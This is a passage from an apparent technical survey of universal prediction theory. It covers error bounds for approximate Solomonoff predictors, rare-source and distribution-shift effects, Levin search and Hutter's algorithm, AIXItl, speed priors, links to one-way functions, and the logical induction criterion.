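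Now suppose the slack is a percentage, so the search returns a hypothesis whose score is within 1 per cent of the best. Li and colleagues prove that with such slack the total error can be infinite for every value of $\lambda$ and every percentage, however small. Consider a fair coin and the false hypothesis that it lands heads 55 per cent of the time. The false hypothesis's score grows by an average of 1.007 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for the true hypothesis. After a million tosses it is about 7,000 bits behind, which is overwhelming evidence against it. But the best score is then about a million bits, so the slack is 10,000 bits and the false hypothesis is still acceptable. Both the gap and the slack grow in proportion to the data, so the search can keep returning the false hypothesis forever, making every forecast wrong by 0.05. A fixed slack of 100 bits would have ruled it out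 after about 14,000 tosses.

These infinite errors are worst cases. A search with a 1 per cent slack might choose the fair coin every time, but the size of the slack does not guarantee it. This matters because people usually measure a model's loss per symbol, and if that loss stays 1 per cent above the best attainable, the total slack grows with the data.

### A predictor close to the mixture

One can also approximate the mixture directly, by training a predictor on many sequences. Each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random according to the prior weights. The predictor with the lowest possible expected log loss on such data is the mixture $\xi$, so training a neural network on them should push it towards $\xi$. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what follows if the trained predictor $\rho$ comes close but does not get all the way. They measure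 the shortfall by the approximation gap,

$$\eta=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)},$$

which is the number of bits by which the predictor's expected log loss on a whole sequence exceeds the mixture's.

To see what the gap allows, take a source $\mu$ with weight $w$. By dominance, any history that $\mu$ produces with probability $p$ turns up in training with probability at least $wp$. A bad forecast after that history therefore adds to $\eta$ at least $w$ times what it costs on $\mu$'s own sequences. It follows that on those sequences, the squared differences between the forecasts of $\rho$ and $\xi$ total at most $(\ln 2)\,\eta/w$. The mixture's own squared error is at most $(\ln 2)\log_2(1/w)$. The square roots of these totals behave like distances, so they add:

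$$S\le(\ln 2)\left(\sqrt{\log_2\frac{1}{w}}+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{w}}\right)^2.$$

Li and Teng's main theorem has a simpler form, which also limits the extra log loss:

$$S\le\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The factor in front is about 1.10. Take a source with a weight of $2^{-20}$ and a predictor with a gap of only 0.01 bits over the whole sequence. The exact mixture's total squared error is at most about 14. For the approximate predictor, the simpler formula gives a bound of about 11,500 and the sharper one about 7,900. The error is still finite, so the forecasts converge, but nearly all of the bound comes from the term $\eta/w$. The gap would have to be below 0.00002 bits for that term to be no larger than $\log_2(1/w)$.

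For more complex sources, the limit stops being useful. For the 1,000-bit source from earlier, the limit is about 693 under the exact mixture, but about $10^{299}$ with a gap of 0.01 bits.

### The rare-prefix construction

Li and Teng show that errors of this size can occur. They take a source that prints one definite sequence and find a prefix of it that almost no other source would produce. The mixture gives this prefix a probability $q$ of at least $w$; suppose that $q = w = 2^{-20}$. They then build a new predictor that agrees with the mixture except after this prefix, where it forecasts one half for each of the next $N$ bits as long as the source's sequence continues.

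Each altered forecast adds at most one bit of loss, and training reaches it with probability at most $q$, so the alterations add at most $Nq$ bits to the gap. With an allowance of 0.01 bits, $N$ can be 10,485. But when the predictor is used on this source, the prefix is certain to appear, and 10,485 useless forecasts in a row follow it. Each has a squared error of one half, so together they add about 5,200. The upper limit of 7,900 is therefore less than twice the total squared error in this case.

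In Solomonoff's mixture, infinitely many computable sources have a suitable prefix. For these sources the possible error is of order $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, which doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The proof uses prefixes that contain a long incompressible string. A source that prints such a string has to contain it, and much simpler sources produce it by chance too rarely to make the prefix common.

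### Why the average stays small

The same predictor does well on average when sources are drawn according to the prior weights. Li and Teng prove that its average squared error then exceeds the mixture's by at most $(\ln 2)\,\eta$, which is less than 0.007 for a gap of 0.01 bits.

The proof uses the fact that the mixture's forecast is an average of the sources' forecasts. Suppose two sources are equally likely after some history, and they assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to the next symbol being 1. The mixture forecasts 0.5, so its squared error from the true probability is 0.09 whichever source is true. A predictor that forecasts 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16 on the first source and 0.04 on the second, which averages 0.10. The increase of 0.01 is exactly the square of the difference between 0.5 and 0.6. The same is true at every step, so the excess error, averaged over all sources,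 equals the total squared difference between $\rho$ and $\xi$ on training data, and the gap limits that total.

The limit of 14 for the mixture, the limit of 11,500 for one source and the average excess of 0.007 are therefore consistent. In the rare-prefix construction, the error of 5,200 affects a source that is drawn about once in a million times, so it adds only 0.005 to the average. That is most of the allowance, so the predictor cannot have errors this large on many other sources of similar weight. This does not follow from the limit for a single source, which assumes that the whole gap falls on that source and would therefore give an infinite total if averaged over infinitely many sources.

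The squared differences between $\rho$ and $\xi$ total less than 0.007 on average, so bad cases, meaning sources on which they total more than 1, have a combined weight of less than 0.7 per cent. If sources occur in the same proportions as in training, the approximation will rarely be noticeable.

Li and Teng suggest that this may help explain why language models score well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, but do badly on some rare tasks. They point to earlier experiments in which a small network trained to imitate a larger one improved on average but got worse on uncommon classes. The theorems show that a small gap is compatible with this pattern, but not that training tends to put a network's errors on rare sources, since Li and Teng placed the errors in their example by hand.

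### A changed test distribution

People often use a predictor on a different mix of sources from the one in its training data. Suppose that no source is more than $C$ times as common in use as it was in training. Li and Teng compare the trained predictor with the mixture that has the new weights, and prove that its average excess error is at most

$$(\ln 2)\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2.$$

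With a gap of 0.01 bits, the limits are as follows.

| Largest increase in any source's share, $C$ | Limit on the average excess error |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 28 |
| 1,048,576 (only the source of weight $2^{-20}$) | 7,900 |

Part of this loss would occur even with the exact mixture, because its prior is wrong for the new conditions. This accounts for up to 6.9 of the 28 in the row for 1,000.

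For a family of sources, $C$ depends on the family's combined share of the training data. If a million tasks together make up a thousandth of the training weight, then $C$ is 1,000 for a test that draws from them in their original proportions, although each task is far rarer than that. The predictor may still do badly on any one of them. Developers can protect an important family by giving it more of the training data. With a share of 10 per cent, $C$ is 10 and the limit is about 3.2, provided the retrained predictor reaches the same gap on the new data. The other tasks then have a smaller share, so their limit gets slightly worse.

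The choice of reference machine matters much more for an approximate predictor than for the exact one. If the translator between two machines is $c$ bits long, the exact predictor loses at most about $c$ bits. For an approximate predictor trained on one machine's prior and tested on the other's, the bound contains the term $4^c\eta$. With a 200-bit translator, $4^c$ is about $10^{120}$, so a small gap on one machine guarantees nothing useful on the other.

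Li and Teng also look for training methods that would protect rare sources. If the training data carry labels for broad categories of task, one can minimise the excess loss of the worst category instead of the overall average. One can also train on the square of each sequence's total log loss, which penalises rare, very large losses more heavily. The limit then depends on the square root of $1/w$ instead of $1/w$, but it gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The gap in that result is also defined by the new training objective, so the two limits are not directly comparable.

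### When the forecasts guide actions

When an agent uses forecasts to choose its actions, those actions affect which forecasts it will need next. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends Li and Teng's analysis to this case. The predictor learns to forecast the environment's responses while one policy chooses the actions, but the agent later follows a different policy. Suwandi measures the mismatch by a coverage ratio, $\kappa$, which is the largest factor by which any situation becomes more common under the new policy. If the training policy took some action in one episode out of 1,000 and the agent always takes it, $\kappa$ is 1,000.

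The rarity of the task and the rarity of the action can multiply, so the term $\eta/w$ in the error limit becomes $\kappa\eta/w$. If a task makes up a millionth of the training episodes and the action occurs in a thousandth of that task's episodes, the two occur together about once in a billion episodes, and a bad forecast there hardly affects the training loss. For the source of weight $2^{-20}$ and a gap of 0.01 bits, the limit rises from 7,900 to about 7.3 million.

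The rarity of the task and the rarity of the action combine only once the agent has seen evidence of which task it faces. Before then, its situation looks the same as it would in the common tasks, so training has covered it well and only the rarity of the action matters. Once observations identify the task, later forecasts depend on data in which both the task and the action were rare, even if the identifying observation comes after the rare action.

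Suwandi proves that the multiplication is unavoidable in the worst case. For a single universal mixture and one fixed pair of policies, infinitely many computable environments allow an excess error of order $\kappa\eta/w$. For each of these environments, a computable predictor can make errors of this size, so requiring the predictor to be computable does not remove the problem.

For planning, the question is how much reward the agent loses by relying on $\rho$ instead of $\xi$. Suwandi scales the total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and shows that an agent that plans perfectly with its learned model loses at most

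$$\sqrt{2(\ln 2)\,\kappa\eta}$$

compared with one that plans with the exact mixture. Here $\kappa$ has to cover both agents' policies. With a gap of 0.01 bits and perfect coverage, the loss is at most 0.12. With $\kappa=100$, the formula gives more than 1, which is no guarantee at all. The square root is unavoidable when two options are nearly equal in value. If the best policy beats every other by a clear margin, a small enough gap ensures that the agent chooses it. For a margin of 0.1 and $\kappa=10$, a gap below about 0.0007 bits is enough.

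Planning tends to make matters worse, because a planner looks for the actions its model rates highest, including those the model overestimates. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent chooses a sequence of 20 binary actions. Every sequence earns the reward with probability 1/2, except twenty 0s, which earns it with probability 1/4. The learned model is correct except that it gives twenty 0s a probability of 3/4. Random actions produce that sequence about once in a million training episodes, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the gap. But the planner chooses that sequence, which halves its chance of a reward.

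The opposite mistake can go unnoticed forever. Suppose training always used a safe action that succeeds half the time, and the model puts an untried action's chance of success at 10 per cent when it is really 90 per cent. The gap is zero because every forecast tested in training is correct. The agent keeps choosing the safe action and never discovers its error, much like the agent with the dogmatic prior.

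A guarantee is still possible if the agent has only a small chance of entering poorly covered situations. Suwandi's limit on the error in a policy's estimated value is that chance plus a square-root term for the well-covered situations. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of reaching a situation that is more than 10 times as common as in training, and the gap is 0.001 bits, the estimate is wrong by at most about 0.07. This result applies even if the agent sometimes does things that never occurred in training, which would make $\kappa$ infinite.

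### What nobody can check for a real model

All of Li and Teng's and Suwandi's guarantees require a known upper bound on $\eta$, and nobody has one for a real language model. A predictor's expected log loss is the exact mixture's loss plus $\eta$. One can estimate this total by testing the predictor on new data, but finding $\eta$ also requires knowing the exact mixture's loss. If a second model has a lower loss on the same data, the difference gives only a lower bound on the first model's $\eta$.

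The prior weights are also unknown. Nobody has a list of the sources behind a collection of human writing or knows what share each one contributed, so nobody can say whether a given task has a weight of one in a thousand or one in a trillion. If the true source is missing from the mixture, the limits for individual sources do not apply.

The universal mixture presents a more basic obstacle, since Suwandi proves that no single computable predictor can keep the gap below a fixed limit at every sequence length. The proof uses Putnam's construction to build a sequence on which the predictor loses at least 0.68 bits per step. If that sequence has weight $w$ in the mixture, the gap after $H$ steps is at least $0.68wH-1$ bits. Li and Teng's limits for infinitely long sequences therefore do not apply to any program that approximates a universal mixture, although their limits for any fixed length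 remain valid. In practice this obstacle is remote. If the weight is $2^{-1000}$, for example, this lower bound is positive only after more than $10^{301}$ steps.

A more serious problem is that $\eta$ is the total gap over a whole sequence. A model that is only 0.01 bits worse than the mixture on each symbol has a gap of 10 bits after 1,000 symbols. For the source of weight $2^{-20}$, the error limit is then about 7.3 million, but the squared error over 1,000 steps can never exceed 2,000. Training may also be unable to remove some of the gap. Suwandi gives the example of an environment that tosses a fair coin and then repeats the result. A model that cannot remember the first symbol has a gap of at least one bit, however long it trains.

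Learning from a finite number of sequences adds another problem. A predictor may give zero probability to something possible that never occurred in its training data, which makes the gap infinite under log loss. Li and Teng avoid this by measuring closeness in squared error instead. They show that the expected extra error from limited data then falls exponentially with the number of training sequences, but the rate in their proof depends on the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If every 50-bit sequence is possible, the proof needs more than $10^{30}$ training sequences before it gives a useful bound. It also assumes that test sequences are no longer than the training sequences, and Li and Teng list longer ones as an open problem.

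Researchers could check the assumptions in small artificial settings. If the list of tasks is finite, all the probabilities are simple fractions and the length is fixed, a program can calculate the mixture exactly and the gap to any precision. Suwandi proposes using such settings to measure how close trained predictors come to the worst cases, but notes that no finite test of this kind can certify a predictor for the universal mixture.

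## What can be guaranteed when computing time is limited?

Some algorithms provably solve any problem of a certain kind almost as fast as the best program for it, and some computable predictors provably learn every source whose probabilities a fast program can calculate. However, the proofs treat the time spent searching through programs as a constant, which roughly doubles with each extra bit in the program being sought. A fast predictor that learned every source a fast program can generate would break most modern cryptography. Complexity theorists widely believe that no such predictor exists, but nobody has proved it.

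### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin, who had earlier made Solomonoff's prior precise, published a general search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the method as running all programs in parallel and giving each program $p$ of $l(p)$ bits a share $2^{-l(p)}$ of the computing time. These shares add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. The method checks each output as it is printed and stops at the first correct solution.

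Suppose that $p$, with the computer to itself, would need $T$ steps to find a solution and check it. By the time the whole search has taken

$$2^{l(p)}\times T$$

steps, $p$ has received $T$ of them. The search is therefore at most $2^{l(p)}$ times slower than $p$. This holds for every program at once, including those that nobody has thought of, and the factor does not depend on the size of the problem.

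For a 100-bit program, the factor is about $1.3\times10^{30}$. If the program runs in a thousandth of a second, the search could take $4\times10^{19}$ years, about three billion times the age of the universe. For a 20-bit program with the same running time, the search would take at most 17 minutes. Levin search can therefore be useful when a very short program solves the problem, and Hutter cites some machine learning problems that researchers solved with it.

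Levin search's guarantee helps little when the fastest algorithm takes many bits to write down, as a recent discovery shows. The problem 3-SAT asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Researchers had long assumed that the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Because solutions to 3-SAT are easy to check, Levin search has matched the new algorithm since 1973, up to a constant factor, on every list of conditions that has a solution, although nobody knew it. But if the new algorithm takes 10,000 bits to write down, that factor could be as large as $2^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{3{,}010}$.

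### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's algorithm also works when solutions are hard to check, and it reduces the slowdown factor to 5. The user supplies a slow but correct program, or any other exact specification of the problem. The algorithm runs three processes side by side. The first uses 10 per cent of the computing time to search through all the proofs in a formal system for proofs that some program $p$ always gives the specified answer within a time limit $t_p$. The second uses another 10 per cent to calculate these time limits for the given input. The third uses the remaining 80 per cent to run whichever program currently has the lowest limit, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until a program finishes.

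For every program $p$ with such a proof, the total time on input $x$ is at most

$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\times(\text{time to calculate }t_p(x))+c_p,$$

where $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on the input. Restarting with doubled limits wastes at most a factor of 4, and using only 80 per cent of the time raises this to 5.

Hutter's example is multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices, which takes about $2n^3$ operations by the schoolbook method. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports on a new method that takes about $n^{2.25}$ operations. If the formal system can prove the new method correct and bound its running time, then Hutter's algorithm, given only the schoolbook method in 2002, would already have run within a factor of about 5 of the new method's time on large enough matrices.

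The difficulty is the constant $c_p$, which covers the search for the proof. It is about $2^{l}$ times some smaller factors, where $l$ is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, $c_p$ is more than $10^{2{,}400}$ steps, so "large enough" means matrices with more than $10^{1{,}000}$ rows. Hutter admits that the constants are tremendous and presents the theorem partly as a warning about statements that leave constants out.

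Hutter's theorem needs the restriction to programs with proofs because some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s that every program for such a problem has a much faster rival. The restriction excludes rivals that nobody can prove correct. The formal system cannot prove that Hutter's algorithm is correct, since that would amount to proving the system's own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

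The algorithm would eventually produce a computable predictor's forecasts faster, but it could not make them more accurate. It does not help with Solomonoff's predictor, because no program computes that predictor.

### AIXItl, a computable universal agent

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, a version of AIXI with a limit $t$ on computing time and a limit $l$ on program length. AIXItl considers programs that propose an action and estimate the future reward at each step, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. A program could therefore always be selected by giving absurdly high estimates. To prevent this, AIXItl first goes through all proofs up to some length $l_P$ and keeps only programs proven never to overestimate the reward that AIXI's universal mixture would expect from them. It then runs every remaining program for at most $t$ steps of computation each time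 it chooses an action.

The preparation takes time of order $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$, and each action takes time of order $2^l\,t$. If each program is limited to 100 bits and a thousandth of a second, one action could take $4\times10^{19}$ years, as in the example of Levin search. The preparation takes even longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

The optimality theorem for AIXItl is also weaker than it sounds. It states that AIXItl's estimate of its reward is always at least as high as that of any program that stays within the limits on length and computing time and has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its reward. The theorem therefore ranks programs by their provable estimates, so a program that acts very well but can justify only a low estimate counts as less intelligent than one that can justify a higher estimate.

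*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also describes a simpler agent, but its guarantee is limited by the agents it is compared with. In chess, it does at least as well as any player that calculates all continuations by brute force in time $t$, and takes about $2^l\,t$ to do so. But a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly, so the guarantee would be worth little even without the factor $2^l$.

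### Speed priors

In Levin search, one extra bit of program length costs as much as a doubling of the running time. A speed prior applies the same exchange rate to belief. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant that stays closer to Solomonoff's:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

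The sum runs over the programs $p$ that print $x$, as in Solomonoff's prior, but each program's contribution is divided by $t(p,x)$, the number of steps $p$ takes to print $x$. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior has the same form, with $2^{-2|p|}$ in place of $2^{-|p|}$.

A 20-bit program might need $2^{60}$ steps to print the data, while a 40-bit program needs $2^{20}$. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program about a million times as much weight. $S_{Kt}$ gives the shorter program a weight of $2^{-80}$ and the faster one $2^{-60}$, so the faster program gets about a million times as much. Both speed priors are computable because very slow programs contribute so little that a calculation can leave them out and still bound its error.

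The penalty for slowness raises the bound on the predictor's total log loss surprisingly little. Suppose that a 100-bit program prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence in $n^2$ steps. It contributes $2^{-100}/n^2$ to the prior, so the total log loss is at most $100+2\log_2 n$ bits. After a million bits of data, this bound is 140 bits, compared with 100 for Solomonoff's predictor. The number of mistakes is therefore also at most 140. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the limit is about 240.

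Filan and colleagues prove a similar bound for $S_{Kt}$ on random sources. Its expected regret grows at most in proportion to $\log n$ if a program can calculate the source's probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time (a number of computing steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data length). Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, $S_{Kt}$ may keep making serious errors forever, but Leike shows that the share of predictions with such errors tends to zero.

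Nobody has a comparable bound for Schmidhuber's prior on random sources. A program that copies $n$ coin tosses from its input is at least $n$ bits long, and Schmidhuber's prior counts that length twice. The proof so far allows one extra bit of loss per toss, which is no guarantee. Filan and colleagues suspect that no good bound exists.

The better guarantee comes with a higher cost of calculation:

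| | Schmidhuber's prior | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sources with a proven bound | deterministic, polynomial time | deterministic or random, polynomial time |
| Time to calculate, any data | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time to calculate, data from a polynomial-time program | polynomial | exponential |

These running times are for the methods that Filan and colleagues give, and faster methods may exist. For 50 bits of arbitrary data, their method for Schmidhuber's prior takes roughly $2^{100}$ steps. For $S_{Kt}$, even 10 bits can take more than $2^{1{,}000}$. The polynomial in the bottom row also has a large constant, about $2^{200}$ (or $10^{60}$) if the program that generates the data is 100 bits long.

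No method can calculate either prior in polynomial time on all data, even approximately. If one could, Putnam's construction would give a sequence that a program can print in polynomial time and on which every guess is wrong. This would contradict the bounds, which allow only about $\log n$ mistakes on such a sequence.

Vladimir Vovk avoided this problem in 1989 by fixing the limits in advance. Suppose that, after $n$ bits of data, each source may use $n^3$ steps and $10\log_2 n$ bits of its program. There are only $n^{10}$ programs of that length, and Vovk proved that some polynomial-time predictor learns every source within such limits. But it fails to learn some sources that need more time, and a source cannot use all of a 100-bit program until $n$ reaches 1,024, when there are $2^{100}$ programs to search. Legg's short predictor, which has a limit of $2^n$ steps, requires the same kind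 of search.

### One-way functions

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the search. In RSA encryption, the public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can read the messages. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that AIXI would need almost no data to learn to decode them, since the public key already determines the primes and the decoding rule is short. The only difficulty is the computing time needed to find the primes.

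A program can calculate a one-way function in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time program can reverse it on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, but nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. A proof would also settle the question of P versus NP by showing that some problems with easily checked solutions are not easy to solve.

Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby proved around 1990 that if one-way functions exist, so do secure pseudorandom generators, whose output no fast predictor can usefully forecast. According to *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026), such generators would rule out an efficient universal predictor, even one allowed a polynomial number of observations and a constant fraction of errors. The paper proves a similar result for quantum computers that predict quantum data, under a quantum version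 of the assumption that one-way functions exist.

Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) observed in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* that the converse also holds, so that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not". Let $M_T(x)$ be Solomonoff's prior with computation limited to $T$ steps. By dominance, its forecasts are good for every source that a short program can simulate within that limit, so the difficulty lies in estimating $M_T(x)$.

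Suppose a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all inputs make the reference machine print $x$ within $T$ steps. A random sample of far fewer than $2^k$ inputs probably contains none of these, and a sample of far more probably contains at least one. To estimate $k$, the forecaster can take samples of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and look for the first that contains an input that prints $x$. The samples soon become too large to check every input, but a simple formula can generate them. Finding an input that prints $x$ then means inverting a function that is easy to compute. If no one-way functions exist, a fast program can do this for typical data.

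Impagliazzo and Levin stated the result without a full proof, and few people took it up for decades. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that one-way functions exist exactly when time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is hard to calculate for typical strings. This complexity, $K^t(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. Hirahara and Nanashima then proved a precise version of the prediction result in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). Pessiland is a hypothetical world in which many problems are hard on typical inputs but no one-way functions exist, so the hardness is of no use for cryptography. Their result shows that efficient prediction would at least be possible in Pessiland.

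The efficient predictor in this result succeeds on typical sources, meaning most of those that a short, fast program would produce at random. It can be slow on others because its running time grows exponentially with the source's computational depth. This depth is roughly the length of the source's shortest fast description minus the length of its shortest description of any speed.

*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) covers every source that a fast program can simulate, under the stronger assumption that a fast program can find, for any string $x$, a number that is at least $K(x)$ and not much more than $K^t(x)$. For a source of 1,000 bits, one version of the paper's predictor needs about a million symbols of data, ignoring a constant factor, to give forecasts within 0.1 of the truth at 90 per cent of steps. Even an algorithm with unlimited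 time would need about 100,000.

Their assumption is false if one-way functions exist. The assumed program could tell a pseudorandom string from a truly random one, because only the pseudorandom string has a short program, which is also fast.

None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new 3-SAT algorithm that refutes it takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open and one-way functions may still exist. The algorithm does weaken candidate one-way functions computed by circuits whose size is proportional to the input length, because one can now invert them in less than exponential time by translating the task into 3-SAT. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey from the same month, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) note that researchers do not know whether hard problems are hard on typical inputs,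 or whether such hardness would support secure cryptography.

### Structure that a fast predictor can use

Suppose each entry in a sequence gives the product of two large random primes, followed by the primes themselves. A predictor with unlimited time can factor the product and forecast the primes perfectly. A fast predictor that cannot factor large numbers has to treat the first prime as random. If the primes came before their product, any predictor could multiply them and forecast the product.

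Without time limits, describing one item and then a second with the help of the first takes about as many bits as describing both together, whichever item comes first. Theorists call this property symmetry of information. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) proves that, for one natural time-bounded measure of complexity, the property fails on typical strings exactly when one-way functions exist. So if one-way functions exist, a short, fast program for a whole sequence does not guarantee that a fast predictor can forecast it.

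Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) prove, without relying on unproven assumptions, that a polynomial-time program can forecast a source accurately at almost every step if and only if the source is prequentially compressible. To define this property, they divide the sequence into blocks and describe each block by a fast program that can read all the earlier ones. The source is prequentially compressible if these descriptions are, on average, only slightly longer per symbol than the log loss of a forecaster who knows the source. The theorem covers forecasts of one bit at a time to any fixed accuracy, and leaves open whether the same holds for forecasts of long blocks.

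This result defines learnable structure for an observer with limited time, and its proof supplies an explicit family of algorithms that predicts any source that some polynomial-time algorithm can predict. To forecast a bit, an algorithm in this family repeatedly runs the reference machine on all the earlier blocks and random input until the output begins with the part of the current block seen so far. It then uses the next bit of that output as its forecast.

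This is random search through programs, and the constant is again enormous. If the best predictor for a source takes 100 bits to describe, the description of every block grows by 100 bits. To keep this addition to 0.1 bits per symbol, each block must be 1,000 bits long, and matching the start of a block by chance can then take up to about $2^{1{,}000}$ attempts. Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that the algorithm may be too slow for practical use. They contrast it with large language models, which work well but have no such guarantee, and ask whether some algorithm could both work well and have the guarantee.

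*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cryptographic obstacle by setting an easier task. At each step the learner receives an item, guesses whether its label is 0 or 1, and then sees the true label. An unknown process generates the items, and a fixed rule from a known class determines the labels. For example, the items could be numbers, and the rule could assign 1 to every number above some cutoff. Even for this simple class, no learner can keep its share of mistakes low if an adversary chooses the numbers. But a single algorithm can keep it low for every polynomial-time process that might generate them. The same holds for every class with a small VC dimension, which is the largest number of items that the rules in the class can label in every possible way.

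The algorithm prepares for the real items by drawing artificial data sets from a universal simulator, a mixture of all processes within the time limit. It never has to work out how the observed data would continue, which a predictor must do and which is hard if one-way functions exist.

Even so, the method needs far more artificial data sets than anyone could generate. With $N$ artificial data sets and $T$ real items, the upper bound on the share of mistakes includes a term of about $k/\log_2(1+N/T)$, where $k$ is the complexity of the process in bits. For a 100-bit process, reducing this term to 10 per cent requires $N$ to be about $2^{1{,}000}$ times $T$. Voitovych and colleagues prove that, in general, this trade-off is close to the best possible.

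Much better results are possible for narrower families of processes, such as physical systems whose state changes linearly, with some random noise. A program can efficiently simulate how observed data from these processes might continue. If the learner also has a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in the class, it runs in polynomial time, and its share of mistakes exceeds the best rule's by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

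## Does logical induction give a computable ideal that can be analysed?

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, it can be computed exactly, and many good properties follow from one short criterion. But the criterion concerns only the long run, so the probabilities can be worthless for any finite length of time, and no program can calculate when they become reliable.

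### Uncertainty about mathematics

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone who knows the program may still be unsure what it will print, and only more calculation can resolve that doubt. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1+1=2" logically implies "the digit is a 7", so anyone certain of the first statement would have to be certain of the second.

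No program can obey these rules in full. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that probabilities are at best limit-computable if they give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1 and add up correctly for statements that exclude each other. If a program could even approach such probabilities from below, it could go through all the statements of arithmetic and accept or reject each one, always keeping the combined probability above zero. It would then produce a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which Gödel showed no program can do. Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computability of no use to finite reasoners. They suggest weaker rules, such as requiring only that someone who has learned A and "A implies B" also accepts B.

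### Why a mixture of programs can go wrong

An alternative is to apply a time-limited version of Solomonoff's mixture to a list of yes-or-no mathematical questions, which Garrabrant (2015) tried in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* and called a failed attempt. The method draws random programs, favouring short ones, and relies on those whose answers match the answers known so far.

The following example shows the failure. Let $f(n)$ be a bit that takes $2^n$ steps to compute, and suppose that no faster program can do better than to treat it as a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time. Each even-numbered question $n$ asks for $f(n)$. Question $2k+1$ asks whether $f(2k+1)$ and $f(10^k)$ differ. The forecaster has $n^2$ steps to answer question $n$.

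Question 7 therefore asks whether $f(7)$ and $f(1000)$ differ. The forecaster has 49 steps, which is too few to compute either value, so the right probability is $2\times\tfrac13\times\tfrac23=\tfrac49$. Question 1000 asks for $f(1000)$. The forecaster has a million steps, which is enough to compute $f(7)$ but far too few to compute $f(1000)$, so the right probability is 1/3.

However, a program that guessed an answer to question 7 can now work out which value of $f(1000)$ would make that guess correct, and give it as the answer to question 1000. Its second answer is then right whenever its first was, whereas a program that makes a fresh guess has to guess correctly twice. When the true answers arrive, the programs that relied on their earlier guess have the better record, typically by a factor of nearly 2 for each value of $k$, so they come to dominate the mixture. They answer 1 to question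 1000 with probability 4/9 or 5/9, depending on $f(7)$, so the mixture never settles on 1/3.

In ordinary sequence prediction, the forecaster sees the answer to question 7 before it has to answer question 1000. Answers to mathematical questions can arrive much later and in a different order.

### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. On day $n$, a market sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 dollar for each statement $\phi$, and a share in $\phi$ is worth 1 dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list $D_n$ of proved statements. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at each day's prices, and their computing time may grow only polynomially with $n$.

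While statements remain undecided, a trader's holdings have no single value. The criterion therefore values them in every "world", meaning every assignment of true and false that respects words such as "and" and "not" and agrees with $D_n$. If $T_i(\mathbb{P})$ is the trade on day $i$, including the cash paid or received, then a trader exploits the market when the set of values

$$\Bigl\{\mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\mathbb{P})\Bigr)\;:\;n\ge1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ a world that agrees with }D_n\Bigr\}$$

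has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a bounded amount and can gain without bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

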